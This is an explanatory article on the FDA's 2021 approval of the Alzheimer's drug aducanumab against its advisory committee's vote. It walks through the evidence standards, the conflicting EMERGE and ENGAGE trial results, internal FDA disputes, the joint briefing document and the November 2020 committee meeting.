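# The FDA's approval of aducanumab against its advisory committee's vote, and the resignations that followed

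## How the FDA approves drugs and what its advisory committees do

Aducanumab (Aduhelm) is an Alzheimer's drug from the biotechnology company Biogen. On 6 November 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, presented the evidence for the drug to its Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel of mostly outside experts. Ten of the eleven voting members said the one trial with a positive result could not reasonably serve as primary evidence that aducanumab works, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 on a different legal ground, accelerated approval, which it had never asked the committee to vote on. Three committee members resigned in protest. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the inspector general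 of the FDA's parent department, covered 24 accelerated approvals and found cause for concern in three, including aducanumab's. By then Biogen had announced it would stop selling the drug.

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. It usually impairs memory first, then reasoning, and eventually the ability to manage daily life. Clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid beta build up between the nerve cells of patients' brains, and doctors can see these amyloid plaques on a scan. Aducanumab, given by infusion into a vein, is an antibody that binds to amyloid and helps the body clear it. Clearing plaque does not necessarily slow the loss of memory and function, and much of the dispute was about whether it does. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Billy Dunn (2021), the director of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, told the committee's chair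 that aducanumab was the first new treatment for the disease since 2003 and the first to target amyloid.

### Substantial evidence

Until 1962 a company had to show only that its drug was safe. That year Congress also began requiring "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Under the law, this means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. In such a trial, investigators typically assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, keep patients and doctors from knowing who is taking which, and choose the main outcome and the analysis in advance. These steps are meant to separate the drug's effect from normal changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

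The FDA has generally read the law as calling for at least two such trials, each convincing on its own. It explained why in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019), draft guidance issued eleven months before the committee met. The main reason is that a single trial can succeed by chance. At the usual statistical threshold, a drug with no effect has a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to beat placebo in one trial, but only a 1-in-1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials.

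The credibility of a positive result also depends on how likely the drug was to work before it was tested. Suppose that one candidate drug in ten works, and that a trial detects a working drug nine times out of ten. Of 1,000 candidates, 90 working drugs would pass one trial, along with 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones, so a fifth of the positive results would be false. After a second trial, 81 working drugs would remain and, on average, less than one useless one. The starting odds were probably no better in Alzheimer's research, which had produced no new treatment since 2003. A second trial also gives some protection against bias or fraud at a particular site, which can't be detected with a significance test. The FDA considers two trials of different design potentially more persuasive than two identical ones, because identical trials can share a hidden flaw.

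By 2020, the FDA routinely accepted one pivotal trial (the main trial behind an application) rather than two. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market that year had only one, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive.

A single trial can suffice if it is large and runs at many centres, though no one site should account for most of the effect. In the 2019 draft, the FDA generally limited this to trials showing a very persuasive effect on deaths, on severe or irreversible illness, or on the prevention of a potentially serious disease, where a second trial would be impracticable or unethical. For example, once a trial has clearly shown that a drug prevents deaths after heart attacks, giving another group of patients a placebo to confirm the result would be hard to justify.

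Since 1997 the law has also allowed the FDA to rely on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". This can come from trials of the same drug in a related disease, other drugs of the same class, or records of how the disease progresses without treatment. Evidence of how the drug works can also count, if scientists understand the disease well enough.

Biogen had run two large trials of the same design, and only one was positive. The FDA had written in the 2019 draft that it would need to consider a single positive trial alongside any inconsistent findings from other trials, which could weaken the overall evidence.

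The FDA has since changed how many trials it normally requires. In February 2026, two of its most senior officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that one pivotal trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. In June the FDA issued a revised draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Its treatment of conflicting trials is, if anything, stricter than before. Under the draft, a trial that finds no effect, and is precise enough to rule out a meaningful benefit, could call the positive trials into question unless there is a "clear and compelling explanation" for the difference.

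### Traditional and accelerated approval

To get traditional approval from the FDA, a company must ordinarily show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive. For accelerated approval, which the FDA has used since 1992 for serious conditions, the company can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint. This is a marker, such as a laboratory result or scan finding, that stands in for a direct measure of benefit.

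Tumour shrinkage is the usual example. A company that wants traditional approval for a cancer drug might show that patients who take it live longer. For accelerated approval, it may be enough to show that the drug shrinks tumours, if the FDA judges that shrinkage in that cancer is reasonably likely to predict longer survival. Doctors can measure shrinkage within months, whereas a difference in survival may take years to emerge, so patients can get the drug sooner, but with the risk that it won't extend their lives even if it shrinks their tumours.

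Some surrogates have stronger evidence behind them. Many trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so a company with a new blood-pressure drug does not generally have to show that the drug itself prevents them. The FDA calls markers like blood pressure validated surrogates and accepts them for traditional approval. Accelerated approval is for markers whose link to benefit is plausible but unconfirmed.

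The statute's standard for this link is "reasonably likely," but HHS OIG noted that neither federal law nor the FDA defines a precise threshold for it. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about a marker and still disagree about whether it qualifies. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA may draw on epidemiology, the biology of the disease, pharmacology and other scientific evidence. It also takes into account the condition's severity and rarity, and whether patients have alternatives.

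Accelerated approval formally requires substantial evidence, as traditional approval does, but the argument has two steps. The company must first provide substantial evidence that the drug changes the marker. The FDA must then judge whether that change is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and here the statute lets it use evidence from outside controlled trials. The agency has most of its discretion in this second judgement. Dunn wrote that there was substantial evidence that aducanumab reduced plaque, and that the reduction was reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. Critics mostly attacked the second claim.

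Since the benefit is still unconfirmed when the drug goes on sale, the FDA normally requires the company to run another trial, and it can withdraw approval if that trial fails. Withdrawal can be slow. In 2011 the agency gave accelerated approval to hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug to reduce the risk of preterm birth. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, the company declined to take the drug off the market, and the FDA did not complete the withdrawal until April 2023. In December 2022, after the FDA had approved aducanumab, Congress gave the agency a faster withdrawal procedure and the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

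### Who sits on an advisory committee

When a decision raises a hard scientific question, the FDA can ask an advisory committee for independent advice. The FDA counts 33 of these committees, one of which has 18 panels. A committee usually has nine standing members. Most are physicians, statisticians and other scientists, and there is usually a consumer representative as well. An industry representative joins the discussion on behalf of companies in general but cannot vote.

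The FDA's Commissioner, who heads the agency, appoints advisory committee members for terms of up to four years. Anyone may nominate a candidate or themselves, though the FDA typically gets names from professional societies, universities and government agencies. The fields of expertise on the Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee, which considered aducanumab, include neurology, neuropathology, epidemiology and statistics. The Commissioner can also remove a member for good cause, including a demonstrated bias that prevents objective advice.

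Advisory committee members count as special government employees, so federal conflict-of-interest law applies to them. Before a meeting, they fill in a form listing any stocks, consulting work, grants, contracts and employment that might create a conflict with the meeting's topic, according to the FDA's *Introduction to Conflicts of Interest* (2024). A member with a financial interest that the matter could affect may not take part without a waiver or an exemption. The FDA (2008) has said it may grant a waiver when, for example, its need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. Because the screening is specific to the topic, an expert may be able to take part in the meeting on one drug but not in the meeting on another.

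The FDA can also invite temporary voting members to a meeting to supply expertise that the standing members lack. The FDA's *Draft Meeting Roster* (2020) for 6 November lists seven standing members with a vote and four temporary ones: a Parkinson's disease specialist, a biostatistician, a neuroscientist from the National Institute on Aging and a patient representative. The agency had picked more than a third of the voters for that one meeting. The result of the vote shows no sign that this gave the agency influence over the outcome.

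### Questions and votes

The FDA decides whether to consult a committee, and the director of the division reviewing the product usually makes that decision. The number of committee meetings fell from 38 in 2024 to 11 between January and 6 November 2025, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter of the consumer group Public Citizen.

FDA staff also set the agenda and write the questions. A chair may propose a vote on something else, but the FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) advises the chair to check first with agency officials that the question is appropriate, fits the announced topic and will not compromise the conflict-of-interest screening. Members can raise other points in discussion, but they normally vote only on the questions the FDA has asked.

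Under the same guidance, voting questions should be neutral and have few qualifiers. Members should vote simultaneously, because people who vote in turn may follow those who voted before them. Each member's name and vote then go on the public record, and members may explain their reasons.

The FDA says it "seriously considers" the committee's deliberations and votes, and then makes its own decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* gives the Commissioner "sole discretion" over any matter that a committee has considered. Robert Califf, who led the agency under President Biden, thought that committees should not advise on approval at all, since "that decision should be made by full-time civil servants." *Worst Pills, Best Pills* replied that without votes, the FDA or a company could more easily spin a long discussion and disregard the advice.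 The aducanumab case lends this argument some support, because a vote of ten to none is harder to reinterpret than a transcript of a day's debate.

Even a clear vote applies only to the question the FDA asked. In some meetings the FDA asks, more or less directly, whether it should approve a product. In others it asks about the evidence, such as whether a particular trial shows that a drug works. A member might find a trial convincing and still oppose approval because of the side effects. Supporting approval despite finding the evidence unconvincing is harder to defend, because the law requires substantial evidence for approval. But a member who rejects the evidence for one approval route may still think the drug qualifies through the other.

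All four voting questions in the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) for the aducanumab meeting concerned evidence. The FDA did not ask the committee to vote on whether it should approve the drug, or on whether a reduction in plaque was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It had previously asked a committee to vote on a surrogate endpoint for eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A majority voted that the company had not provided substantial evidence of an effect on a surrogate endpoint reasonably likely to predict benefit, but the FDA approved eteplirsen in 2016 anyway. A vote on plaque in November 2020 would not have bound the agency either, but it would have put the advisers' judgement of the surrogate on the record before the FDA relied on it.

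## The aducanumab trials and the split inside the FDA, 2019 to 2020

Biogen tested aducanumab in two large trials with the same design, ENGAGE (Study 301) and EMERGE (Study 302), which began a month apart in 2015. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues reported the results for the company in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (2022). The patients were 50 to 85 years old, had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and had amyloid plaque on a brain scan. Investigators at 348 sites in 20 countries randomly assigned them in equal proportions to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo, given by infusion every four weeks for 76 weeks. In EMERGE, 1,638 patients received at least one infusion, as did 1,647 in ENGAGE.

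The main outcome was the change by week 78 on the CDR-SB (Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes), an 18-point scale on which higher scores mean greater impairment. A rater scores the patient on memory, orientation, judgement, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care, based partly on what the patient and a carer report. Biogen expected patients on placebo to worsen by about 2 points, and made the trials large enough to detect a difference of half a point.

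The dose depended on whether a patient carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. About two-thirds of the participants did. Carriers are also more prone to the drug's main side effect, amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), areas of swelling or small bleeds visible on brain scans. Biogen therefore began with a high dose of 6 mg per kilogram of body weight for carriers and 10 mg for non-carriers. The low dose was 3 mg for carriers and 6 mg for non-carriers. In March 2017, after early data suggested that doctors could manage ARIA, Biogen amended the protocol to raise the carriers' high dose to 10 mg. Patients worked up to their target dose over 24 weeks, so a full course at the new dose included 14 infusions of 10 mg. ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE by the time of the amendment, so fewer of its carriers could receive a full course.

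### The futility analysis and the results

Partway through a trial, statisticians may check whether it still has a reasonable chance of success, so that patients don't go on taking a drug that isn't working. Biogen planned to treat both trials as futile if every dose group in both had less than a 20% chance of finishing with a statistically significant benefit. To estimate that chance, the statisticians used pooled data from the two trials to predict how the remaining patients would do. This made sense if the drug had about the same effect in both.

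By the cut-off date of 26 December 2018, when about half the patients had had time to reach week 78, the high-dose group in EMERGE had declined 18% less than the placebo group, while the high-dose group in ENGAGE had declined 15% more. Pooling the trials largely cancelled out these opposite results. The chance of success for every dose group fell below the threshold for continuing, and Biogen stopped both trials on 21 March 2019. When it later repeated the calculation for each trial separately, the high dose had a 59% chance of success in EMERGE and none in ENGAGE. Under the trial plan, those figures would not have required stopping the trials.

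Patients continued to attend their visits between December and March, still without knowing which treatment they were receiving. The results from these visits gave Biogen 65% more observations than it had used in the futility analysis. The table shows the outcome for this larger data set. The low-dose figures come from *Aducanumab Data Review* (Budd Haeberlein, 2021), a presentation by the Biogen executive in charge of the programme.

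| | EMERGE (Study 302) | ENGAGE (Study 301) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received an infusion | 1,638 | 1,647 |
| High dose against placebo, CDR-SB points | −0.39 (22% less decline) | +0.03 (2% more decline) |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to +0.33 |
| p-value, high dose | 0.012 | 0.833 |
| Low dose against placebo, CDR-SB points | −0.26 (15% less decline) | −0.18 (12% less decline) |
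| p-value, low dose | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Scanned high-dose patients below a proposed cut-off for amyloid | 48% | 31% |

The high dose in EMERGE slowed decline by about 0.4 points over 18 months. (*Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, puts the slowing at 23% rather than 22%.) The high-dose group also did better than the placebo group on three secondary measures of thinking and daily activities. In ENGAGE, the high dose had no measurable benefit for patients on any of the four scales, although it cleared a good deal of plaque.

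Biogen took the data to the FDA in June 2019, and the two agreed to analyse it together. Congressional staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them over the following year, as they reported in *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), written for two House committees, Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. The FDA's statisticians helped at first, but the neurology staff stopped inviting them to the working meetings around October 2019, when the work turned to explaining the ENGAGE results.

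### Biogen's explanation of ENGAGE

Biogen's main explanation was that too few patients in ENGAGE had received enough of the drug. Across the trials, the median total dose in the high-dose groups was 116 mg per kilogram for patients who enrolled before the 2017 amendment and 153 mg per kilogram for those who enrolled after it. ENGAGE had more of the early patients, and its high-dose group lost about a sixth less plaque than EMERGE's. Budd Haeberlein then looked only at patients who, given their enrolment date and genes, could have received all 14 infusions of 10 mg per kilogram. These patients had a similar benefit over placebo in both trials.

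This analysis was post hoc, chosen by Biogen after seeing the data, and it left out most of the patients. Only 161 people in one trial and 180 in the other qualified, from high-dose groups of about 550 each. A second analysis compared patients who had received more than eight uninterrupted infusions of 10 mg with similar patients on placebo, and again the two trials agreed. They did not agree for patients with an intermediate number of infusions, according to the minutes of an internal FDA council that heard both sides in spring 2021. The minutes are in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of FDA documents. Selecting patients by the infusions they actually received creates a further problem. People who can take the drug for months without a break may differ from those who can't, so random assignment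 no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

Tristan Massie, the statistician who reviewed the application for the FDA's Office of Biostatistics, tested the dose explanation by comparing the low and high doses in ENGAGE after the amendment. If low exposure was the problem, the high-dose group should have done better than the low-dose group, but the two groups changed by about the same amount.

Biogen's other explanation was that ENGAGE's high-dose group happened to include more people whose disease was progressing unusually fast, and that their results hid the benefit to everyone else. There were very few of these patients, and Massie reported that excluding three of the four outliers made no difference to the result. However, the minutes also mention an analysis in the background materials in which the result was sensitive to outliers at a range of cut-offs. Biogen also assumed that these patients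 would have declined quickly without the drug. A researcher at the drug company Chiesi, commenting on the Alzforum article, pointed out that the drug might have harmed them, in which case excluding them would remove a side effect from the data.

### Massie's objections to the positive trial

Massie also doubted EMERGE, so even a complete explanation of ENGAGE would not have satisfied him. If raising the dose had produced the benefit, high-dose patients who enrolled after the amendment should have declined more slowly than those who enrolled before it, but Massie found hardly any difference. The placebo group's average decline, however, increased from 1.51 points before the amendment to 1.75 after. He suggested that "a randomly worsened placebo" could account for the whole pattern of results.

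Craig Mallinckrodt of Biogen replied that the differences in placebo decline had very little effect in Biogen's own analysis. The FDA's neurology reviewers added that placebo patients in EMERGE had still declined by less than the 2 points Biogen had assumed when planning the trial. Neither reply explains the low-dose group's results. The amendment did not raise that group's dose, but its advantage over placebo also grew, because its decline held steady while the placebo group's got steeper. That can't be due to a higher dose, but it could be due to a chance shift in the placebo group. It's also possible that the later recruits were declining faster and that both doses slowed their decline, but then the size of the dose would matter less than Biogen's explanation required.

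Massie's second concern was that side effects had revealed who was taking the drug. In EMERGE, 35% of the high-dose group had ARIA with swelling, against about 3% of placebo patients across the two trials. Many of those affected had to pause treatment and have extra scans, so the patients and some of their doctors could guess that they weren't getting the placebo. Patients and carers who believe the patient is getting a new drug may describe daily life more hopefully, and the CDR-SB depends partly on what they say.

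As a precaution, Biogen used raters who did not treat the patients and did not know about their scans. Mallinckrodt said the result held when the company excluded every rating made after a patient developed ARIA. Massie considered this correction insufficient because it removes far more patients from the drug groups than from the placebo group, so the groups are no longer comparable. Blinding the raters also does not change what a carer believes. The results on different scales only partly fit his suspicion. EMERGE's largest benefit, 87%, was on a scale of behavioural symptoms that relies on the carer's account, and its smallest, 18%, was on a short cognitive test, where hope should matter less. But the benefit on a longer cognitive test was 27%, more than on the CDR-SB.

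ENGAGE is the better check on whether unblinding explains the benefit seen in EMERGE. ARIA was just as common in ENGAGE, affecting 36% of the high-dose group, but that group did no better than placebo on the CDR-SB. Unblinding may have inflated the EMERGE result, but it is hard to see how it could have produced a benefit in one trial and none in the other.

The early stop also left almost half the patients in EMERGE without a week-78 rating, so the main analysis relied on a statistical model that in effect estimated the missing scores from earlier visits and from patients who had finished. Biogen and the FDA had also simulated how the trials might have ended, to judge whether they could interpret the data. Massie objected that simulating the rest of a trial always leaves more doubt than completing it. He noted that the benefit appeared only at week 78, the visit with the most missing data,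 and argued that a difference at a single visit could not prove that the drug slows the disease.

Budd Haeberlein and colleagues replied that they had tried several other assumptions about the missing scores and got similar results each time. Most of the scores were missing because Biogen stopped the trial before patients reached week 78. This also helps their case, since such patients are less likely to be unusual than those who dropped out because they were getting worse. However, the patients affected by the stop had enrolled last, under the new dosing rules, and the FDA's statisticians doubted that those who had finished were similar enough to stand in for them.

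Massie's fourth objection concerned patients without APOE4. They had a 10 mg target from the beginning and generally received more infusions at that dose than carriers did, so on Biogen's theory they should have benefited most. Massie found that in EMERGE only carriers benefited, and that non-carriers tended to do slightly worse on the drug than on placebo. He concluded that either the drug didn't work in non-carriers or the dose mattered less than Biogen claimed. In the high-dose group, 43% of carriers had ARIA with swelling, compared with 18% of non-carriers, so the patients who appeared to benefit most were also the most likely to have guessed their treatment.

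Biogen described the same trial differently. According to Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, the high dose had at least a small numerical advantage on the CDR-SB in every subgroup the company had specified in advance. The council minutes contain a milder version of Massie's point, that non-carriers generally responded less than carriers in both trials. Small subgroups often give erratic results. In EMERGE, for example, patients in Spain seemed to benefit and patients in Italy didn't. This is a reason not to conclude that aducanumab fails in non-carriers, and also to be cautious about the results from Biogen's full-dose patients in ENGAGE, who were a small subgroup too.

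Biogen seems to have been right that the secondary results in EMERGE counted. Massie said that under the trial's plan, they could count only if the low dose had also beaten placebo, which it had not. But Budd Haeberlein and colleagues described a plan in which success with the high dose on one measure allowed a test of the high dose on the next, regardless of how the low dose did. By that rule, all three secondary results count. They make it less likely that the CDR-SB result was a fluke of one scale, but they come from the same patients, so a placebo group that happened to do badly could have affected all of them.

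### PRIME and the link between plaque and decline

Biogen had only one positive trial and needed confirmatory evidence, so it offered PRIME (Study 103), a small early trial, mainly of safety, in which successive groups of patients received different doses. After about a year, the 32 patients on 10 mg had declined 67% less on the CDR-SB than those on placebo, a far larger effect than in EMERGE.

Massie thought PRIME too weak for this role. Its investigators had treated the clinical scales as exploratory and had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Patients on 3 mg did better than patients on 6 mg, which is not what one would expect if higher doses worked better. Non-carriers did better than carriers, the reverse of EMERGE. Some patients had also started standard Alzheimer's drugs during the trial, and when Massie excluded them, the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.1, above the usual threshold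 for significance.

PRIME's defenders at the 2021 council meeting attributed the difference in size to dosing, since PRIME's patients had received 10 mg from their first infusion, while those in EMERGE took months to reach it. This doesn't address an objection that Daniel Gillen, who chairs the statistics department at the University of California, Irvine, made in a comment to Alzforum. He argued that Biogen had almost certainly gone ahead with the two large trials because PRIME looked good, so PRIME could not independently confirm them. Companies rarely pay for trials of this size without an encouraging early result, so many drugs that later fail have one too.

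Massie also asked whether patients who lost more plaque declined less, and found little or no such relationship among individual patients in EMERGE. Biogen itself reported a correlation of 0.19 for the CDR-SB in that trial, where 1 would be a perfect match, and no correlation in ENGAGE. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists answered that data on individuals can obscure a relationship that is clear between groups. Across the three trials, groups that lost more plaque did tend to decline less. Massie replied that this pattern depended heavily on PRIME. The high-dose group in ENGAGE also didn't fit the pattern, because it lost more plaque than the low-dose group but didn't decline any less. The argument became more important in 2021, when the FDA turned to plaque as a surrogate endpoint.

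### The joint briefing document

Before an advisory committee meeting, the FDA and the company normally each write a background paper for the members. For aducanumab, the Office of Neuroscience decided to write a single paper with Biogen, partly to avoid repeating facts. The FDA had used this format nine times before, always for cancer drugs, according to the House staff report. The cancer office settled the FDA's own position before drafting began, but the Office of Neuroscience did not.

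In September 2019, Massie told an internal meeting of FDA statisticians that aducanumab did not have substantial evidence of effectiveness, but the neurology reviewers weren't there. According to the statisticians, Dunn, the head of the Office of Neuroscience, told them in July 2020 to focus on the EMERGE trial and said they did not have to review ENGAGE. They reviewed both because they saw it as their job to judge the evidence as a whole. The neurology staff said they did not realize how deep the disagreement was until about ten days before the briefing papers were due, when Massie submitted his own review. Dunn recalled contacting the statistics division's leaders about it, but the division's director did not recall a meeting. The FDA was aiming for a decision by December, and the dispute apparently did not reach more senior managers before the advisory committee met.

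By then FDA and Biogen staff had been exchanging drafts for weeks. Biogen saw the FDA's responses to its arguments in advance and received the agency's guidance on Biogen's sections. On 9 October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had written for its own response into Biogen's section. The paragraph appeared there in the final version, where committee members would naturally have read it as Biogen's. Oakes reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (2020) that some members had trouble telling the FDA's perspective from Biogen's.

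The statisticians first learned of the joint document when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due. They had written none of it. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reported that the neurology staff made several changes in response but kept the main argument, that ENGAGE did not undermine the persuasive result in EMERGE. Massie's review, which called for a new trial, became the last appendix. It began on page 246 of more than 300, and the table of contents listed it only as "Appendix 2".

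Biogen continued to defend the document. In February 2021 Budd Haeberlein described it as the first of its kind in the neurology division, and said that "Biogen and the FDA" had concluded that ENGAGE did not meaningfully detract from EMERGE. This was the conclusion of one FDA office, but the joint format made it easy to present it as the agency's.

Public Citizen (2020) had complained that the collaboration compromised the integrity of the FDA's review, and in 2021 the head of the FDA's drug centre ordered an internal inquiry. The staff who conducted it defended the early work with Biogen as appropriate, given the need for treatments and the unusual data, but were more critical of the briefing document. They wrote that it did not appear to give the two FDA teams' views equal weight, and that a joint document "was not an appropriate approach in this instance" because the FDA had no unified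 position. Cancer office staff told the inquiry staff that they would have hesitated to use a joint document in such a case. The inquiry staff recommended that the FDA write joint documents only when its own reviewers agree. They completed their report on 30 May 2021, eight days before the FDA approved aducanumab, and the House committees made it public in December 2022.

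## The committee meeting of 6 November 2020

Because of the pandemic, the committee met online, by audio only, from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. Nathan Fountain, an epilepsy specialist at the University of Virginia, chaired the meeting. The FDA's draft roster lists ten other voters. Joel Perlmutter and John Duda are neurologists, Madhav Thambisetty is a neuroscientist at the National Institute on Aging, and Chiadi Onyike is a psychiatrist. Scott Emerson and Richard Kryscio are biostatisticians, Caleb Alexander is an epidemiologist, and Aaron Kesselheim is a physician and lawyer at Harvard who studies drug approval. A nursing executive represented consumers. The patient representative was a retired pharmacist whose advocacy work was for the Parkinson's Foundation.

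David Knopman of the Mayo Clinic, a member of the committee, did not take part because he had helped to lead one of the aducanumab trials (Marchione and Perrone, 2020, *FDA panel urges rejection of experimental Alzheimer's drug*, Associated Press). He had just published an article with two colleagues arguing against approval, so the conflict-of-interest rules kept out a critic, although the usual worry is that a member with ties to a company will favour its product.

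### The presentations and the public hearing

Biogen and the FDA presented separately, although they had written their briefing document together. Dunn was the only person to present for the agency, according to Pink Sheet's *Flaws Of 'Virtual' Advisory Committees Highlighted At Aducanumab Panel*, and all four FDA participants on the draft roster worked in his Office of Neuroscience. The FDA called Biogen's data "exceptionally persuasive" and "robust". Massie, whose statistical review had reached the opposite conclusion, was not given time to present. Pink Sheet noted that the committee would have heard the dissenting view during the morning session at an ordinary in-person meeting.

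Massie was left out of the live programme, but members knew his views. According to Biogen's *Statement about the FDA advisory committee on aducanumab* (2020), the FDA had said it would post recorded presentations before the meeting, and Massie's narrated slides were on the agency's website. Alzforum reported that members had read his written review and found it convincing. They referred to it repeatedly, and Oakes counted at least three who thanked him in their closing remarks. Leaving him out made members suspicious of the agency. Alexander said it felt as if the audio and video on a television were out of sync. Emerson called the day "terrifically one-sided" and complained that the FDA had given the same conclusions as the company, without a presentation by the statistician who had done "a careful analysis". Members also said that the presenters had "talked down the clock" and had not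 properly answered their questions.

At the public hearing, nearly a dozen patients, relatives and doctors urged the FDA to approve the drug. Some said symptoms had returned when the trials ended and treatment stopped. The Alzheimer's Association also supported approval, and warned that another trial would delay access by four years. Emerson wrote in a set of lecture slides, *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (2022), that Biogen had urged trial participants to testify that they seemed to have benefited.

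Other speakers opposed approval. In its *Testimony Before the FDA’s Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee*, the consumer group Public Citizen said there was no substantial evidence of effectiveness. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that approval would make it harder to recruit patients for trials of other Alzheimer's drugs, since many would prefer to take one already on the market. Perlmutter, who called Alzheimer's treatment a "huge, urgent, unmet need", also warned that approving a drug on weak data risked "delaying good, effective treatments". Written comments to the FDA ran two to one against approval, and most of the critical ones came from neurologists.

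The patients' accounts are hard to interpret because Alzheimer's gets worse with time, so someone who declines after stopping a drug might have declined while still taking it. Emerson proposed testing the accounts with a randomized withdrawal trial. In this design, every patient starts on the drug. The investigators keep those who tolerate it and seem to respond, then switch some of them, chosen at random, to a placebo. If the switched patients decline faster than the rest, the drug was helping. Patients would also spend less time on placebo than in an ordinary trial, which should make recruitment easier.

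### The FDA's questions

The FDA's draft questions paired four topics for discussion with four votes. Members could vote yes, no or uncertain.

| What the FDA asked | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME provide supportive evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
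| In light of the other evidence, is it reasonable to consider EMERGE as primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA did not ask the committee whether to approve aducanumab. None of the voting questions used the legal term "substantial evidence", although the FDA had summarized that standard at the top of the question paper. The agency also wrote there that, when a company relies on one large trial, imaging results or other biomarkers "may complement a clinical endpoint". The Office of Neuroscience made a very similar case for the drug, relying on EMERGE as the one large trial and on the plaque scans as supporting evidence.

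### EMERGE without ENGAGE

The first vote was the most contentious. The FDA asked members to consider EMERGE "independently and without regard for Study 301", which was ENGAGE. Alexander said, "You can’t look at EMERGE in isolation." Michael Gold, the industry representative and a vice-president at the drug company AbbVie, took "particular issue" with the instruction because the two trials had the same design and entry criteria. He could not vote, but his objection is notable because companies in general would gain if the FDA let them set aside a failed trial.

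Suppose a drug does nothing, and each of two trials has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that at least one trial shows a benefit is 4.9% (1 − 0.975 × 0.975), while the chance that both do is only 0.06%. If a company can present the better trial and disregard the other, a useless drug's chance of passing rises from 1 in 40 to about 1 in 20.

Drugs that work sometimes fail trials, so a split result does not prove that a drug is useless. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate drugs, 100 of which work, about 18 of the working drugs would succeed in one trial and fail in the other, but so would about 44 of the useless ones. Seven in ten split results would therefore come from drugs that don't work. The odds for aducanumab were probably worse. Emerson's slides list 26 earlier failures among treatments aimed at amyloid, which suggests that fewer than one in ten such drugs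 work, and ENGAGE did not come close to succeeding.

Emerson suggested at the meeting that, at best, EMERGE's p-value would need adjusting to account for ENGAGE. The unadjusted value of 0.012 is right for a trial that stands alone, but it roughly doubles, to 0.024, for the better of two trials. In his slides, Emerson put the corrected figure at 0.02 or more and wrote that the FDA had historically looked for a value below 0.01 when it relied on a single pivotal trial. EMERGE narrowly missed that threshold even before the correction.

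Another way to take account of ENGAGE is to average the published results of the two trials, weighted by their precision. This gives a benefit of about 0.18 points on the CDR-SB, with a p-value of about 0.10, which is less than half the benefit in EMERGE and not statistically significant. Averaging assumes that the drug had the same effect in both trials, which Biogen disputed.

Alzforum also attributed a much larger number to Emerson, a 40% chance that two identical trials of an ineffective drug would disagree this much and show an apparent benefit in one. This can't be the chance of an ineffective drug producing one statistically significant success and one failure, because that chance is under 5%. Alzforum paraphrased Emerson, and the number is not in his slides, so it is unclear what he meant.

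One calculation gives a figure close to 40%. If the drug does nothing and EMERGE succeeded by luck, the chance that the other trial would do at least as badly as ENGAGE did is about 42%, half of ENGAGE's p-value of 0.833. If this is what Emerson had in mind, his point was that ENGAGE looks like an ordinary trial of an ineffective drug. The figure would not be the probability that aducanumab is ineffective, and it leaves out how unlikely EMERGE's result would be if the drug did nothing.

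The FDA's clinical pharmacologists later reached a very different conclusion by simulating the trials. They judged it "practically impossible" to see the overall pattern across EMERGE, ENGAGE and PRIME if aducanumab were no better than placebo, the FDA (2021) reported in its memorandum on the approval. Emerson wrote that the pharmacologists had tried to use simulation to dispute a comment he made at the meeting, but had not modelled the selection of data. His objection matters because the FDA and Biogen had decided to treat EMERGE as the main evidence after seeing the results of both it and ENGAGE, and a simulation that leaves out that choice will make a chance success look rarer than it is.

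Some members doubted EMERGE even on its own. Thambisetty said it was a "huge concern" that side effects could have revealed who was taking the drug. He and others also stressed how small the benefit was, and members asked whether it was worth the cost and the side effects. Besides brain swelling, Massie had found a 33% higher risk of falls in the high-dose group, which nobody could explain. A researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who was a paid consultant to Biogen, told Alzforum that patients and families would probably value keeping their abilities for longer, but that the field had no consensus on what size of change is meaningful.

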